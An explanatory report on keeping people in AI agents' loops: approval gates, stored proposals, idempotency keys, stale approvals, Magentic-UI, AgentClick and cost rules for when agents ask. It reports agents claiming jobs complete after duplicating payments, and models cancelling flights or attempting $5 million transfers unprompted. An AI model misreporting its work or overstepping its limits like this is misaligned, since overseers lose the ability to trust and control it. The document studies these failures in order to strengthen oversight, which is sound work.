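# Human-in-the-loop work with AI agents: approving proposals, learning from corrections and curating skills

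## What does it mean to keep a person in an AI agent's loop?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after it answers, an agent reads the result of each step and picks the next one, and along the way it may delete files, spend money or write to strangers. Human-in-the-loop design puts a person somewhere in that cycle. Most often the agent proposes a step, and the person approves, changes or refuses it before it takes effect. Some systems also save the person's changes and use them the next time. Some agents work from written procedures that people have selected or checked.

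The phrase "human in the loop" ordinarily covers much more than approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to any system in which people take an active part by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. On that definition, a worker who tags photographs and an engineer who authorises a database deletion are both in the loop. The word "loop" also has several meanings. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) distinguishes three: ordinary repetition in a computer program, the agent's own cycle of acting and observing, and a newer kind, a written specification that sets when an agent starts, how it checks its work and when it stops. A person who approves an agent's steps is part of the second kind of loop.

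### One refund from start to finish

Imagine an online shop where an AI agent answers customer complaints. A customer writes that one of two lamps arrived broken. The lamps cost $40 each and shipping was $8. The agent looks up the order, finds the price and drafts an email offering a $40 refund.

Each tool call, together with the values the agent fills in, is an *action*, such as looking up the order or sending the email. The lookup runs without approval because it changes nothing, but the email commits the shop's money, so the software holds it and shows it to an employee. The held draft is a *proposal*, a term that also covers a whole plan submitted for a decision. The point where the agent must wait is an *approval gate*. Next to the draft, the employee sees a *trace*, which is the record of the agent's steps, its stated reasons and the results it got back.

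The employee knows that this shop also returns the shipping fee when goods arrive damaged. She changes $40 to $48 and approves, and the email goes out. Her edit is a *correction*, which is any human change to what an agent does or produces, including a rejection with a reason, a spoken objection or a takeover of the job. At a gate, a person can usually approve, edit or reject. LangGraph, a software framework for building agents, offers these three choices (Ou, 2026, *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight*).

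The software then stores the draft, the final version and, if the employee typed one, her reason for the edit. A week later another customer reports a cracked teapot. The agent retrieves the earlier case and includes the shipping fee in its draft, which the employee approves without changes.

Storing an edit is easier than working out what it meant. From the change of $40 to $48 alone, an agent could infer that it should include shipping in refunds for damaged goods, include shipping in every refund, or add eight dollars. Only the first is the shop's rule, but the change is consistent with all three. A written procedure removes the doubt. If the manager writes down the rules for damaged goods, and the agent loads that text whenever such a complaint comes in, the agent has a *skill*, a stored package of instructions, sometimes with small programs attached. This one is a *curated skill* because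 a person wrote it. The term also covers a skill that a person only selected or checked, but not one that an agent wrote for itself and nobody reviewed.

How good is the employee at her gate? Her *catch rate* is the share of wrong proposals that she stops. A *false rejection* is a correct proposal that she stops or spoils, for instance by changing a correct $48 back to $40. Both matter, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose the agent writes 100 drafts, of which 10 are wrong. She catches and repairs 7 of those, a catch rate of 70%, but she also spoils 9 of the 90 good ones. The shop ends up with 3 + 9 = 12 wrong emails, two more than if she had stayed at home. In general, let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct proposals that the reviewer spoils. If she repairs everything she catches, review reduces the number of errors only when

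*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

With 10% of drafts wrong and a catch rate of 70%, she can spoil just under 8% of the good ones before her review does more harm than good. If the agent improves until only 1% of drafts are wrong, the limit falls to about 0.7%. The formula counts every error equally, but no shop would, since stopping one mistaken refund of $4,000 may be worth spoiling many good drafts that involve less money. Because the limit falls as agents improve, the date of an experiment matters a lot in this field. A reviewer who improved the results of an error-prone model in 2024 might only worsen those of a far better one in late 2026.

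### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The clearest definitions come from the debate about robotic weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard law clinic, sorts them by how much a human has to do. With a human in the loop, the weapon uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects targets and fires without any human input.

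The same terms apply to the refund agent. An employee is in the loop if the agent needs her approval before every consequential action, which here means sending a refund email. She is on the loop if the agent sends each email as soon as it writes it while she watches a live list, ready to halt the agent or withdraw a payment. She is out of the loop if she first learns of the refunds from the monthly accounts.

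These categories don't show whether human supervision is effective. Human Rights Watch classed weapons with a nominal supervisor as fully autonomous when the supervision was too limited to make a difference. It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, who wrote that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". An employee who clicks "approve" on three hundred emails an hour is likewise in the loop only on paper. Official wording has not settled how much attention is enough. The US Department of Defense's weapons policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". When that phrase first appeared, Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) asked whether a single operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would meet the standard, and the same question applies to an employee in charge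 of a dozen AI agents.

Programmers have been moving away from step-by-step approval. Macedo describes a slogan that spread in June 2026, urging them to stop prompting their coding agents at each step and instead design specifications under which the agents work alone. He classified fifty such specifications from a public catalogue, the Loop Library. Seventy percent relied mainly on automatic checks, such as a software test or a fixed rule, and only one of the fifty relied mainly on a human checkpoint. Few human checkpoints are to be expected, because the catalogue collects recipes for unattended work and code is easier to test automatically than a refund decision. The figures show what enthusiasts were building in mid-2026, not how most companies run agents that handle money or customers.

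### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have long wanted a finer scale than in, on and out of the loop. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work, through the levels of driving automation, to a scale made for AI agents. That scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), names each level after the user's role. The paper gives the same agent, with the same tools, the same request at every level, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

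| Level | Role of the person | Who does what | The request about generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person plans and decides; the agent helps on demand | The person searches and reads; the agent suggests search terms and summarises |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the person can edit anything or take over | The person edits the agent's plan, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis |
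| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences; the person comments but cannot take over | The agent asks which literature to explore further and revises its work on request |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the person only when it is stuck or when an action is consequential | The person supplies a password and confirms the format of the final document |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything; the person has activity logs and an emergency off-switch | The agent delivers a finished document |

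Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Their main claim is that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only call a calculator has a great deal if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. On an older scale by Morris and colleagues, higher levels of autonomy become available as capability advances, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such definitions. The terms "consultant" and "collaborator" refer to the AI on that scale, but to the person in Feng and colleagues' work.

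Feng and colleagues are right that developers can put a gate in front of any model, however good, but a model's capability still affects its score on their proposed test of autonomy. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then allows approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent passes some threshold of success. The least help it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. A stronger model with the same gates will need less help, and so will score as more autonomous.

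Real products also fit more than one level. The refund agent needs an approver, which is level 4, yet the employee rewrites the draft herself, which Feng and colleagues allow at level 2 and rule out at level 3. The scale is better for describing particular moments in a job than for grading a whole system. Feng and colleagues write that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. About level 4, they ask how to keep approvers from disengaging and rubber-stamping, and they point out that if an agent needs only a simple click to go ahead with something dangerous, levels 4 and 5 carry much the same risks.

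### Three traditions in one job

The approval gate comes from supervisory control, the study of people who oversee machines that mostly run themselves, such as autopilots and, later, weapons. The supervisor plans, instructs the machine, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. Researchers in this field have worried for decades that the more the machine does, the less ready its operator is to take over, which Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983.

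The editable draft belongs to a different line of work, on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the software can take the next step. This work treats the person more as a partner than as a guard. In the late 1990s, interface designers were arguing over whether software should act on users' behalf or give them better tools for acting themselves. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out ways to combine the two approaches and illustrated them with LookOut, a system for scheduling and managing meetings.

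The third strand comes from machine learning, where people label examples, a training procedure adjusts a model to fit the labels, and the model then handles cases that nobody labelled. Seen this way, every email that the shop's employee approves or edits is a potential training example.

With agents, one person has to do all of this. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the user of an agent must prevent unintended harm, as in aviation, and authorise consequential actions, as with weapons. They add that developers may use the same clicks to train the next model. The user also has her own task to finish, which is why she started the agent.

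### What the person is there to do

A person in the loop can prevent harm, improve the result or teach the agent. An employee who stops a $4,000 refund for a $40 lamp prevents harm. When she softens a curt but accurate email, she improves the result, although the original would have done no harm. When she writes down why shipping belongs in the refund, she teaches the agent, but this customer gets the same $48 refund as if she had corrected the amount without explaining why.

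Each purpose needs its own measurement, because a study can find a large benefit on one and none on the others. To measure harm prevention, a study has to count how many of the dangerous proposals the person stops, and improvements she makes to wording don't count. To measure whether she improves the result, it has to compare finished work with and without her and weigh any improvement against the time she spends. To measure teaching, it has to test the agent's later drafts before anyone edits them.

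European lawmakers designed their oversight rule only to prevent harm. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the EU AI Act, requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand and monitor the system, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. As of December 2026 this duty does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, citing delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking compliance. A shop's refund agent most likely falls outside the high-risk class anyway.

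These purposes can also conflict. An employee who fixes every draft without comment gives customers good emails, but the agent may learn nothing from the fixes. An employee who rejects anything doubtful protects the shop but keeps customers waiting. A lapse in review can also affect later work. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight feeds into training. For example, if a tired employee approves a wrong refund and the system treats approvals as examples of good work, the agent learns to repeat the mistake.

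## How does a proposal-and-approval workflow work?

A language model can only request an action, such as sending an email, by writing a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the values to give it. The software around the model, called the *runtime*, reads that text and carries out the call. When the shop's agent drafts its $40 refund, the model has only written a request to use the email tool, which the runtime can hold until an employee has looked at it.

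Developers tell the runtime which requests to hold. With software from LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, they write a policy that lists the tools needing a decision. When the agent calls a listed tool, as it would to send the refund email, the runtime saves the agent's state and pauses. If the employee rejects the call, her reason goes back to the model. Besides approval, edits and rejection, LangChain's current documentation describes a fourth choice, *respond*, for tools whose purpose is to ask the user something. The employee's answer becomes the tool's result. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also handles approvals and questions through one mechanism in its developer toolkit.

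The model receives a rejection differently from a response, though the two look alike on a screen. LangChain warns developers not to use *respond* to refuse an action, because the model treats the message as the result of a successful call. If the employee typed "wait for the manager" into the wrong box, the agent could continue as if the email had been sent. LangChain also advises reviewers to keep their edits small, because a large change may cause the model to re-evaluate its approach and call the tool again.

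### The proposal record

The software must store the request while the agent waits. Quarkus' *Human-in-the-Loop Pattern*, a programming tutorial, gives a complete example for an imaginary car rental company, where an agent decides whether to keep, sell, scrap or donate damaged cars and a person must approve the decision for any car worth more than $15,000. Each proposal is a row in a database. It holds the details of the car, the proposed action and the agent's reasoning, a status (pending, approved or rejected), who decided and why, and the times of the proposal and the decision. Before adding a row, the program checks for a pending proposal about the same car. It also refuses a decision on any proposal that is no longer pending, so a second click on "approve" has no effect.

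A reviewer needs context to judge a proposed action. In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, asks developers to save the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences before notifying anyone, and to highlight the main factors so the reviewer doesn't have to read raw logs. In the lamp example, the reviewer would see the customer's complaint and the order next to the draft.

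The following pseudocode combines features of several frameworks with the safeguards that the next few paragraphs explain.

```
when the model requests a tool call:
    if the policy lets this call run freely:
        run it and return the result
    save a proposal: tool, values, reasoning, evidence,
        conditions, unique key, status = PENDING
    save the agent's state
    notify a reviewer and stop

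when a reviewer decides:
    load the proposal and the agent's state
    if status is not PENDING: stop
    save the decision, reviewer, reason and time
    if APPROVED or EDITED:
        run the tool with the final values and the unique key,
        but only if the conditions still hold
        result = what the tool returned
    if REJECTED: result = "not done" + the reason
    if ANSWERED: result = the reviewer's answer
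    log the result
    resume the agent with the result
```

### Waits of hours or days

The Quarkus tutorial keeps its proposals in a database, but the agent waits in the server's memory, for at most five minutes. If the server restarted during the wait, the manager could still approve the sale of a car and the database would record the approval, but no agent would be left to sell the car. That is good enough for a tutorial, but a business where approval may take until the next day has to save the agent's state as well.

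LangChain's LangGraph saves the agent's state to a database under an identifier, where it can wait indefinitely. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, describes how developers can convert the state to text, store it anywhere and load it when the decision arrives. The agent then continues the same run. If the software instead started a new conversation with the message "approved", the model would have to work out what it had been doing.

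When LangGraph resumes after a pause, it restarts the whole step that contained the pause, so everything before the pause in that step happens again. If the step begins by texting the customer that help is on the way, the customer gets the text twice. LangChain therefore tells developers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate step, or to make them *idempotent*, which means that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Setting an order's status to "under review" is idempotent, for example. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes another solution for agents that write and run their own programs. After an approval, the program restarts from the top, but the runtime takes the results of completed calls from a saved log.

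Changing the approval policy while a request is waiting can also cause trouble. A LangChain developer may require approval for only some calls to a tool, such as refunds above a certain amount, and the runtime applies that rule again when the agent resumes. Suppose the limit is $30 when the agent proposes the $40 refund, and someone raises it to $50 before the employee answers. The refund no longer needs approval, so the runtime ignores her answer and runs the tool, even if she clicked "reject". The software can also change during a long wait, so OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the saved state and keeping the old version of the toolkit installed to finish old runs.

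The workflow also needs a rule for when nobody answers. The Quarkus program treats silence as a rejection, and AWS recommends blocking the action, typically after trying a second reviewer. Cloudflare's example for expense claims sends a reminder after four hours, escalates to a manager after a day and stops waiting after a week. Blocking protects the shop's money but leaves the customer with the broken lamp without a refund, so a reminder is worth the extra code.

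### Paying twice

Suppose the agent also pays the refunds, and the employee has approved a transfer of $48. The runtime sends the request to the bank and gets no answer. Perhaps the request never arrived, or the bank paid and its confirmation got lost. The customer may receive $96 if the runtime tries again, or nothing if it doesn't.

The standard remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique label sent with the request. The bank records each key, and if one arrives a second time, it returns the original result without paying again. The method in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. This works better for automatic retries within seconds than for human approval. If the runtime recomputed the key the next morning, the time window would have changed and the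 bank would treat the request as new. Two genuine $48 refunds to the same customer within one window would share a key, and she would get only one. A random key stored in the proposal record avoids both problems.

Without keys, even a careful model can repeat an action by mistake. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine recent models through 25,930 simulated jobs, such as billing customers and announcing software releases, and made tool calls fail in controlled ways. When an action had gone through and only the confirmation was missing, the strongest models checked the records before retrying and repeated the action in 0.5% of episodes. But when the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing, so they tried again, and the action happened twice in 56% of episodes.

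Li proves with a short argument that better checking can't solve the second case. Suppose that in one world the bank never received the request, and in another it will process the request in two hours. For those two hours, every check gives the same answer in both worlds. In the first world, the agent must eventually retry to get the customer paid. If it retries after one hour there, it will also retry after one hour in the second world, and the customer will be paid twice. Waiting longer helps only if the bank guarantees a maximum delay, and few services guarantee one.

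Once every tool that changed data accepted a key, duplicates in Li's simulation fell from 28% to 4% of episodes. In every remaining case, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the retry, which is a good reason for the runtime, rather than the model, to attach the key. The agents also reported the job as complete in 90% of the episodes where they had duplicated something, so the employee would probably not learn of a second payment from the agent's summary.

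A key prevents a second payment but doesn't show whether the first one went through. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed a small agent runtime at chosen moments and replayed its actions. With saved records and keys, the runtime repeated none of 200 actions, while simpler versions repeated 117. Xu then turned off the step in which the restarted runtime checked the other system to find out what had happened. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the runtime couldn't determine whether it had acted. The full set of protections cut the number of actions per second to about a seventh of the least protected version's, but that hardly matters for an action that has just waited two hours for an employee.

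### A world that changed during the wait

A proposal can become outdated while it waits for approval, for example if a colleague refunds the same customer by phone. LangChain advises developers to read prices, stock and policies again after a long pause, before the agent acts. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further with EffectMatch, a system that ties each approval to the state of the data at the time and lets the agent use it only once. In the paper's example, a company approves the payment of an invoice and then blocks the supplier, which invalidates the approval even though the payment itself hasn't changed.

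The difficulty is deciding which changes matter. The simplest method is to give every order a version number that goes up with each change, and block the action if the number has changed since the agent read the order. But this also blocks the refund when someone has only corrected a typo in the customer's notes. The alternative is to list the conditions the approval depends on and check only those. For instance, the conditions might be that nobody has already refunded the order and that the refund is no more than the customer paid.

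*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared these rules on a test database. The version check blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after harmless changes, while the condition check blocked none of them. Both stopped every unsafe action that the written conditions covered, but the condition check missed all five dangers that the conditions didn't mention. When a person reviews proposals, each needless block gives her another one to read. I therefore expect written conditions to be worth the trouble for routine refunds, with a version check for the rare payment where a missed condition would be expensive.

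The timing of the check also matters. Zheng and colleagues tried a version that first read the data and then wrote the change as a separate operation. When they forced another change between the two, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. The database has to test the conditions and make the change in a single operation. An outside email service can't do that because it has no access to the shop's orders, so the runtime can only check immediately before sending and accept a small risk. The experiment gave another reason to keep bookkeeping away from the model. Phi-4-mini, a small model, miscopied the version number in 43.7% of its proposals, although the Qwen and Gemma models copied it almost perfectly.

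### Approving a plan, an action or a finished product

So far the employee has approved one action at a time. She could also approve the agent's plan before it starts, or the finished work at the end. Suppose the shop shipped sixty lamps with cracked shades and asks the agent to refund the buyers.

| What she approves | A mistake she could notice | A mistake she would probably miss | If she says no |
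|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | The agent intends to search by product name, which would include buyers of sound lamps | One buyer has already had a refund | She rewrites a line |
| Each payment | This payment leaves out the shipping fee | The agent's list is missing nine buyers | One customer waits |
| The finished job | Nine buyers are missing from the list of payments | The agent paid someone twice but listed the payment once | The shop has to recover any money it paid by mistake |

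A plan shows how the agent has understood the job at a point when changing the plan takes almost no effort, and it lets the user add what she knows. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for a charger for a Surface laptop. A plan to look on Amazon is reasonable, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own shop sells the official charger can change it. Plan approval needs hardly any extra machinery. In Snowflake's coding agent, for example, the request to leave planning mode is itself a tool call, and the runtime sends it through the same gate as any other (Snowflake, *Handle approvals and user input*). But a plan can't contain facts that the agent hasn't found yet, and the agent's later steps may not match the plan.

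When the employee approves an action, she sees the exact values, but only for what the agent asked to do. The database's own rules may then make further changes. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the company approves marking an invoice as paid, and a hidden rule in the database also creates a notification that nobody approved. To catch such changes, EffectMatch makes the change provisionally, lists everything that changed and undoes it all if the list differs from what the company approved. In tests on twelve business tasks, it rejected all 39 combinations of task and deliberately introduced fault. The method only works where the software can hold a change back. After a payment has left for another company, EffectMatch can stop the later steps but can't undo the payment.

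A reviewer can tell whether the whole job came out right only from the finished product. Checking at the end is often enough for an unreleased report or piece of code, because rejecting it wastes only the time spent. It is too late for sixty refunds that have already gone out. The finished product can also look fine after a wasteful or risky process, since it doesn't show the failed attempts.

People who publish recipes for unattended coding agents seem to require approval where a mistake would be hard to reverse. The recipes in Macedo's study rarely relied on a person as the main check, but 36% included human approval somewhere, mostly for actions that destroy something, affect a live system, spend money or reach outside parties. Macedo recommends requiring approval for irreversible steps rather than routine ones, citing earlier research in which users trusted plausible-looking plans too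 readily. The 36% figure is based on his own reading of the recipes and counts only written approval steps, so it doesn't show how often anyone refused approval.

### Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype that Microsoft released in 2025, has the user approve plans, actions and products in the same job. An agent called the Orchestrator assigns steps to other agents. WebSurfer operates a browser, Coder writes and runs programs, and FileSurfer handles documents. The Orchestrator can also assign steps to the user.

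In *co-planning*, a person and an agent agree on an editable plan before the agent acts. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of an employee who wants a seat on tomorrow's shuttle to work. If her request is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question. It then shows her a plan, a list of steps in plain English, and she corrects the booking link and the pick-up point before she presses "Accept". The designers considered writing plans as computer programs, which would have allowed more complicated plans but made them harder for users to read.

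During the work, which Mozannar and colleagues call *co-tasking*, the employee watches the agent's browser live. She can pause it at any time, choose a different seat with her own mouse and hand control back. If the plan stops working, the Orchestrator writes a new one and asks her to approve that too. It can also ask for help, for example with a CAPTCHA, but it is instructed to do its best with the other agents first. The researchers settled on that instruction's wording through informal testing. They say the main obstacle to improving it is a lack of data on when an interruption is worth the user's time.

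Before each action, a component called the action guard determines whether the action needs her approval. Developers label every type of action in advance. Scrolling is labeled as never irreversible, so it runs at once, while uploading a file is labeled as always irreversible, so it needs her approval. Clicking a button might be irreversible, since a button can open a menu or buy a ticket, so a second language model checks whether each click needs her approval. She can only approve or refuse an action. If the agent has picked the wrong seat, she has to refuse and then explain, or take over the browser. Other limits don't depend on her attention. The browser and the programs run in isolated containers, and the agent needs permission to visit any site outside a list that the user can set.

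When the booking is done, she can open each step to see what the agent did, or ask follow-up questions, which is called *answer verification*. If she expects to book the shuttle again, the system can turn the record of the job into a reusable plan and save it in a gallery, where she can inspect and edit it. A saved plan that she has checked is close to what this report calls a curated skill. The designers left out memory for personal preferences, such as always wanting a window seat. *Multi-tasking* lets her run several jobs at once, with a marker on any that needs her attention. Mozannar and colleagues expect the main limit to be the user's ability to keep track of them all.

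They ran the system on GPT-4o and o4-mini, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* introduced its successor, MagenticLite, in May 2026. MagenticLite runs on small models and works with the user's own files as well as the browser. According to Microsoft Research, it keeps the approvals, still pausing for logins and irreversible submissions, and lets the user take control at any moment.

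### AgentClick

Many programmers run agents such as Claude Code in a terminal, a text-only window. The agent's reasoning, tool calls and questions all scroll past in one stream, and a user who dislikes one sentence of a draft has to type a description of the change. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) moves the review into a browser. The agent sends its proposal to a small server on the user's computer. The server opens a page designed for that kind of proposal, and the agent waits for the user's response.

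An email appears with buttons to edit, rewrite or delete each paragraph. A plan appears as cards that the user can reorder, change or remove. For code, the user can accept one part of a change, refuse another and attach an instruction to a single line. Other pages show the agent's memory and a record of its steps. In one demonstration, Claude Code had to plan the training of an image-recognition model. In the terminal, it began by asking which of two software libraries to use, without showing the later steps. On the plan page, the user could see every step, and added instructions to save progress every ten rounds of training and keep the graphics processor more than 90% busy.

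AgentClick can also save corrections. When a user edits or deletes something and gives a reason, the system writes the feedback into a text file called MEMORY.md, which the agent reads in later sessions. In another demonstration, the user asked for a lighter tone and emoji in a reply that was too formal, and the agent used that lighter style in its next reply without a reminder. The reason is useful because an edit like the shop employee's $48 is ambiguous without one. The user can also read the memory file and change or remove a lesson that the agent has drawn too broadly.

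Zhuang and colleagues offer these demonstrations as illustrations and didn't run a user study, so nobody knows yet whether people catch more mistakes on these pages than in a terminal. AgentClick adds no code to the agent's own software and relies on written skills for when to submit a proposal and how to read the answer. This makes it easy to add to any agent that can follow instructions. The weakness is that an agent that overlooked the instructions could send the email without asking, unless the user had also blocked the email tool in the agent's own permission settings. LangGraph's runtime, by contrast, holds a listed call whatever the model writes.

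## When should an agent stop and ask?

An agent should ask before acting when the review is likely to prevent more loss than it causes. Suppose the shop's agent is about to pay a supplier $500, and the shop can't get the money back if the payment is wrong.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the action is wrong | 2% |
| *L* | Loss if a wrong action runs | $500 |
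| *d* | Catch rate | 90%, then 13.6% |
| *c* | Cost of one review | $2 |
| *f* | Share of correct actions that the reviewer stops or spoils | 0 |
| *G* | Loss from each of those false rejections | Does not matter while *f* is 0 |

If the payment runs unchecked, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If an employee reviews it, the shop pays for her time, still loses *L* whenever she misses a wrong payment, and loses *G* whenever she blocks a correct one. That adds up to *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*. Subtracting one total from the other gives the rule. The agent should ask if

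*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*

Without review, the shop loses an average of $10 per payment. An employee who catches 90% of the wrong payments saves an average of $9 for $2 of her time, so the review is worthwhile. If she catches only 13.6%, a figure from an experiment in the next section, she saves $1.36, which is less than her time costs.

The shop still loses an average of $10 on each unchecked payment, so it needs a better review or another safeguard. A review that catches more than 20% of the errors would be worth its $2 cost, and showing the employee the invoice next to the payment might be enough to reach that rate. A program that compares the account number with the supplier's records might catch half the errors for a cent, saving almost $5 per payment. Holding payments for an hour so that someone can cancel them would lower *L*. If none of this is possible, the agent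 probably shouldn't be making such payments.

Solving the rule for *p* shows that asking is worthwhile once the chance of an error exceeds (*c* + *f* × *G*) / (*d* × *L* + *f* × *G*). With the careful employee, this threshold is 0.44% for the $500 payment and 5.6% for a $40 refund. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time should therefore ask about the payment and send the refund without asking. If the employee also blocks 5% of correct payments, at a loss of $20 each, the threshold for the payment rises to 0.67%.

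The reasoning is much older than AI agents. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, trace it to Howard's work on the value of information and apply it to a simulated robot arm that has dropped or failed to find an object. The right repair carries a penalty of 1 unit, a wrong repair adds 10, and asking a person carries a penalty of 3. The person gives the correct cause 80% of the time, a useless answer 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. With these values, the robot should ask when its own diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. If the penalty for asking is 6, the threshold drops to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

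Pathak and Krishna then told six small open models the penalty for asking a question. None adjusted to it properly. Three asked every time, however large the penalty, and another asked in only 19–29% of cases even when the penalty was small. Larger models may do better, but a developer can't assume that an agent will apply the rule just because the prompt states the penalties.

### Permission and missing information

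So far the agent has had a complete proposal and needed permission. It may instead lack a fact, such as which of two accounts the supplier now uses. Asking is then worthwhile only if the answer could change what the agent does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states formally that an answer has no value if it changes neither the agent's beliefs, nor its authorization, nor the value of its later actions. A "yes" to a payment can be valuable because it changes the authorization, even if the agent learns nothing else.

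Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, found a way to calculate what a missing fact is worth. They gave agents planning problems, such as scheduling drivers, and hid some of the facts. A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. In between, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short. For each hidden fact, a solver looks for the safest plan, the one whose worse result is best across the two cases where the fact holds and where it doesn't:

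value of the fact = min over plans *x* of max(loss of *x* if the fact is false, loss of *x* if it is true)

Asking a question has no value if the same plan is best whatever the answer, even when the answer has a large effect on the result. In one problem, a candy factory must choose a blend of ingredients without knowing today's prices for glucose syrup and maltose. The true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so asking about it is useless. The maltose price changes the best blend, so it is worth asking about.

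An agent can often look up a missing fact, but only a person can give it permission. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one busy person. Suppose there is an even chance that a supplier's account number is somewhere in the shop's records, and each search has a 60% chance of finding it if it is there. In the model, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 17% and the third 8%, because each failure makes it more likely that the number isn't there. At some point, asking becomes a better choice than searching again.

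An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because it can keep working while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. But each question can delay the answer to another agent's question, so *c* includes that delay as well as the minute it takes to reply. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking based on each task alone gives the best order for answering. In simulations, their method, which estimates how much pairs of tasks delay each other, cut total costs by an average of 18–31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

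Questions about missing facts can also weaken a later review. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before it answered. Two of every three answers broke a requirement that the participant could see on the screen. Those who were asked questions were more satisfied, spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of the wrong ones unchanged. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in the part of the decision that a question had covered. In the cost rule, the questions may have lowered *p* by giving the assistant better information, but they also lowered *d*.

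### Fixed risk tiers

To use the rule, a developer has to estimate the quantities in it. The loss is usually the easiest because it depends mostly on the type of action, so developers commonly sort actions into tiers in advance.

| Tier | Examples in the shop | What the runtime does |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Looking up an order, drafting an email | Runs the action and logs it |
| Costly | Refunding a lamp, ordering stock that can go back for a fee | Asks above a set amount |
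| Irreversible | Paying a new supplier abroad, deleting customer records | Asks every time |

Magentic-UI's action guard works in a similar way, with a second model for doubtful cases. Tiers are easy to inspect and don't depend on the agent's self-assessment, but they are crude. A rule based only on which tool is called treats a $4 refund like a $4,000 one, so it should also check the values passed to the tool. Two hundred $40 refunds add up to $8,000 without any of them exceeding a $50 limit, which is a reason to cap the daily total as well.

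Developers have good reason not to leave the tiers to the model's judgment. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent had to do the task in one version and refuse or ask in the other, where a single changed detail, such as a missing value or a contradictory record, made it wrong to go ahead. An agent that always acted or always refused would score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same.

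The possibility of doing damage hardly affected how often the agents held back. They correctly did so in 58.5% of the tasks that called for changing data and 61.8% of those that only called for a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million, and only the low balance of the simulated account stopped them. Stronger models have come out since this test, but a fixed gate on bank transfers would have stopped all three attempts regardless of the model.

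### Stated confidence

Tiers ignore *p*, so the employee has to review many proposals that are almost certainly fine. The obvious remedy is to have the agent report its confidence and ask only when it is low. This works only if the confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that about nine in ten of the actions the agent rates at 90% should turn out right.

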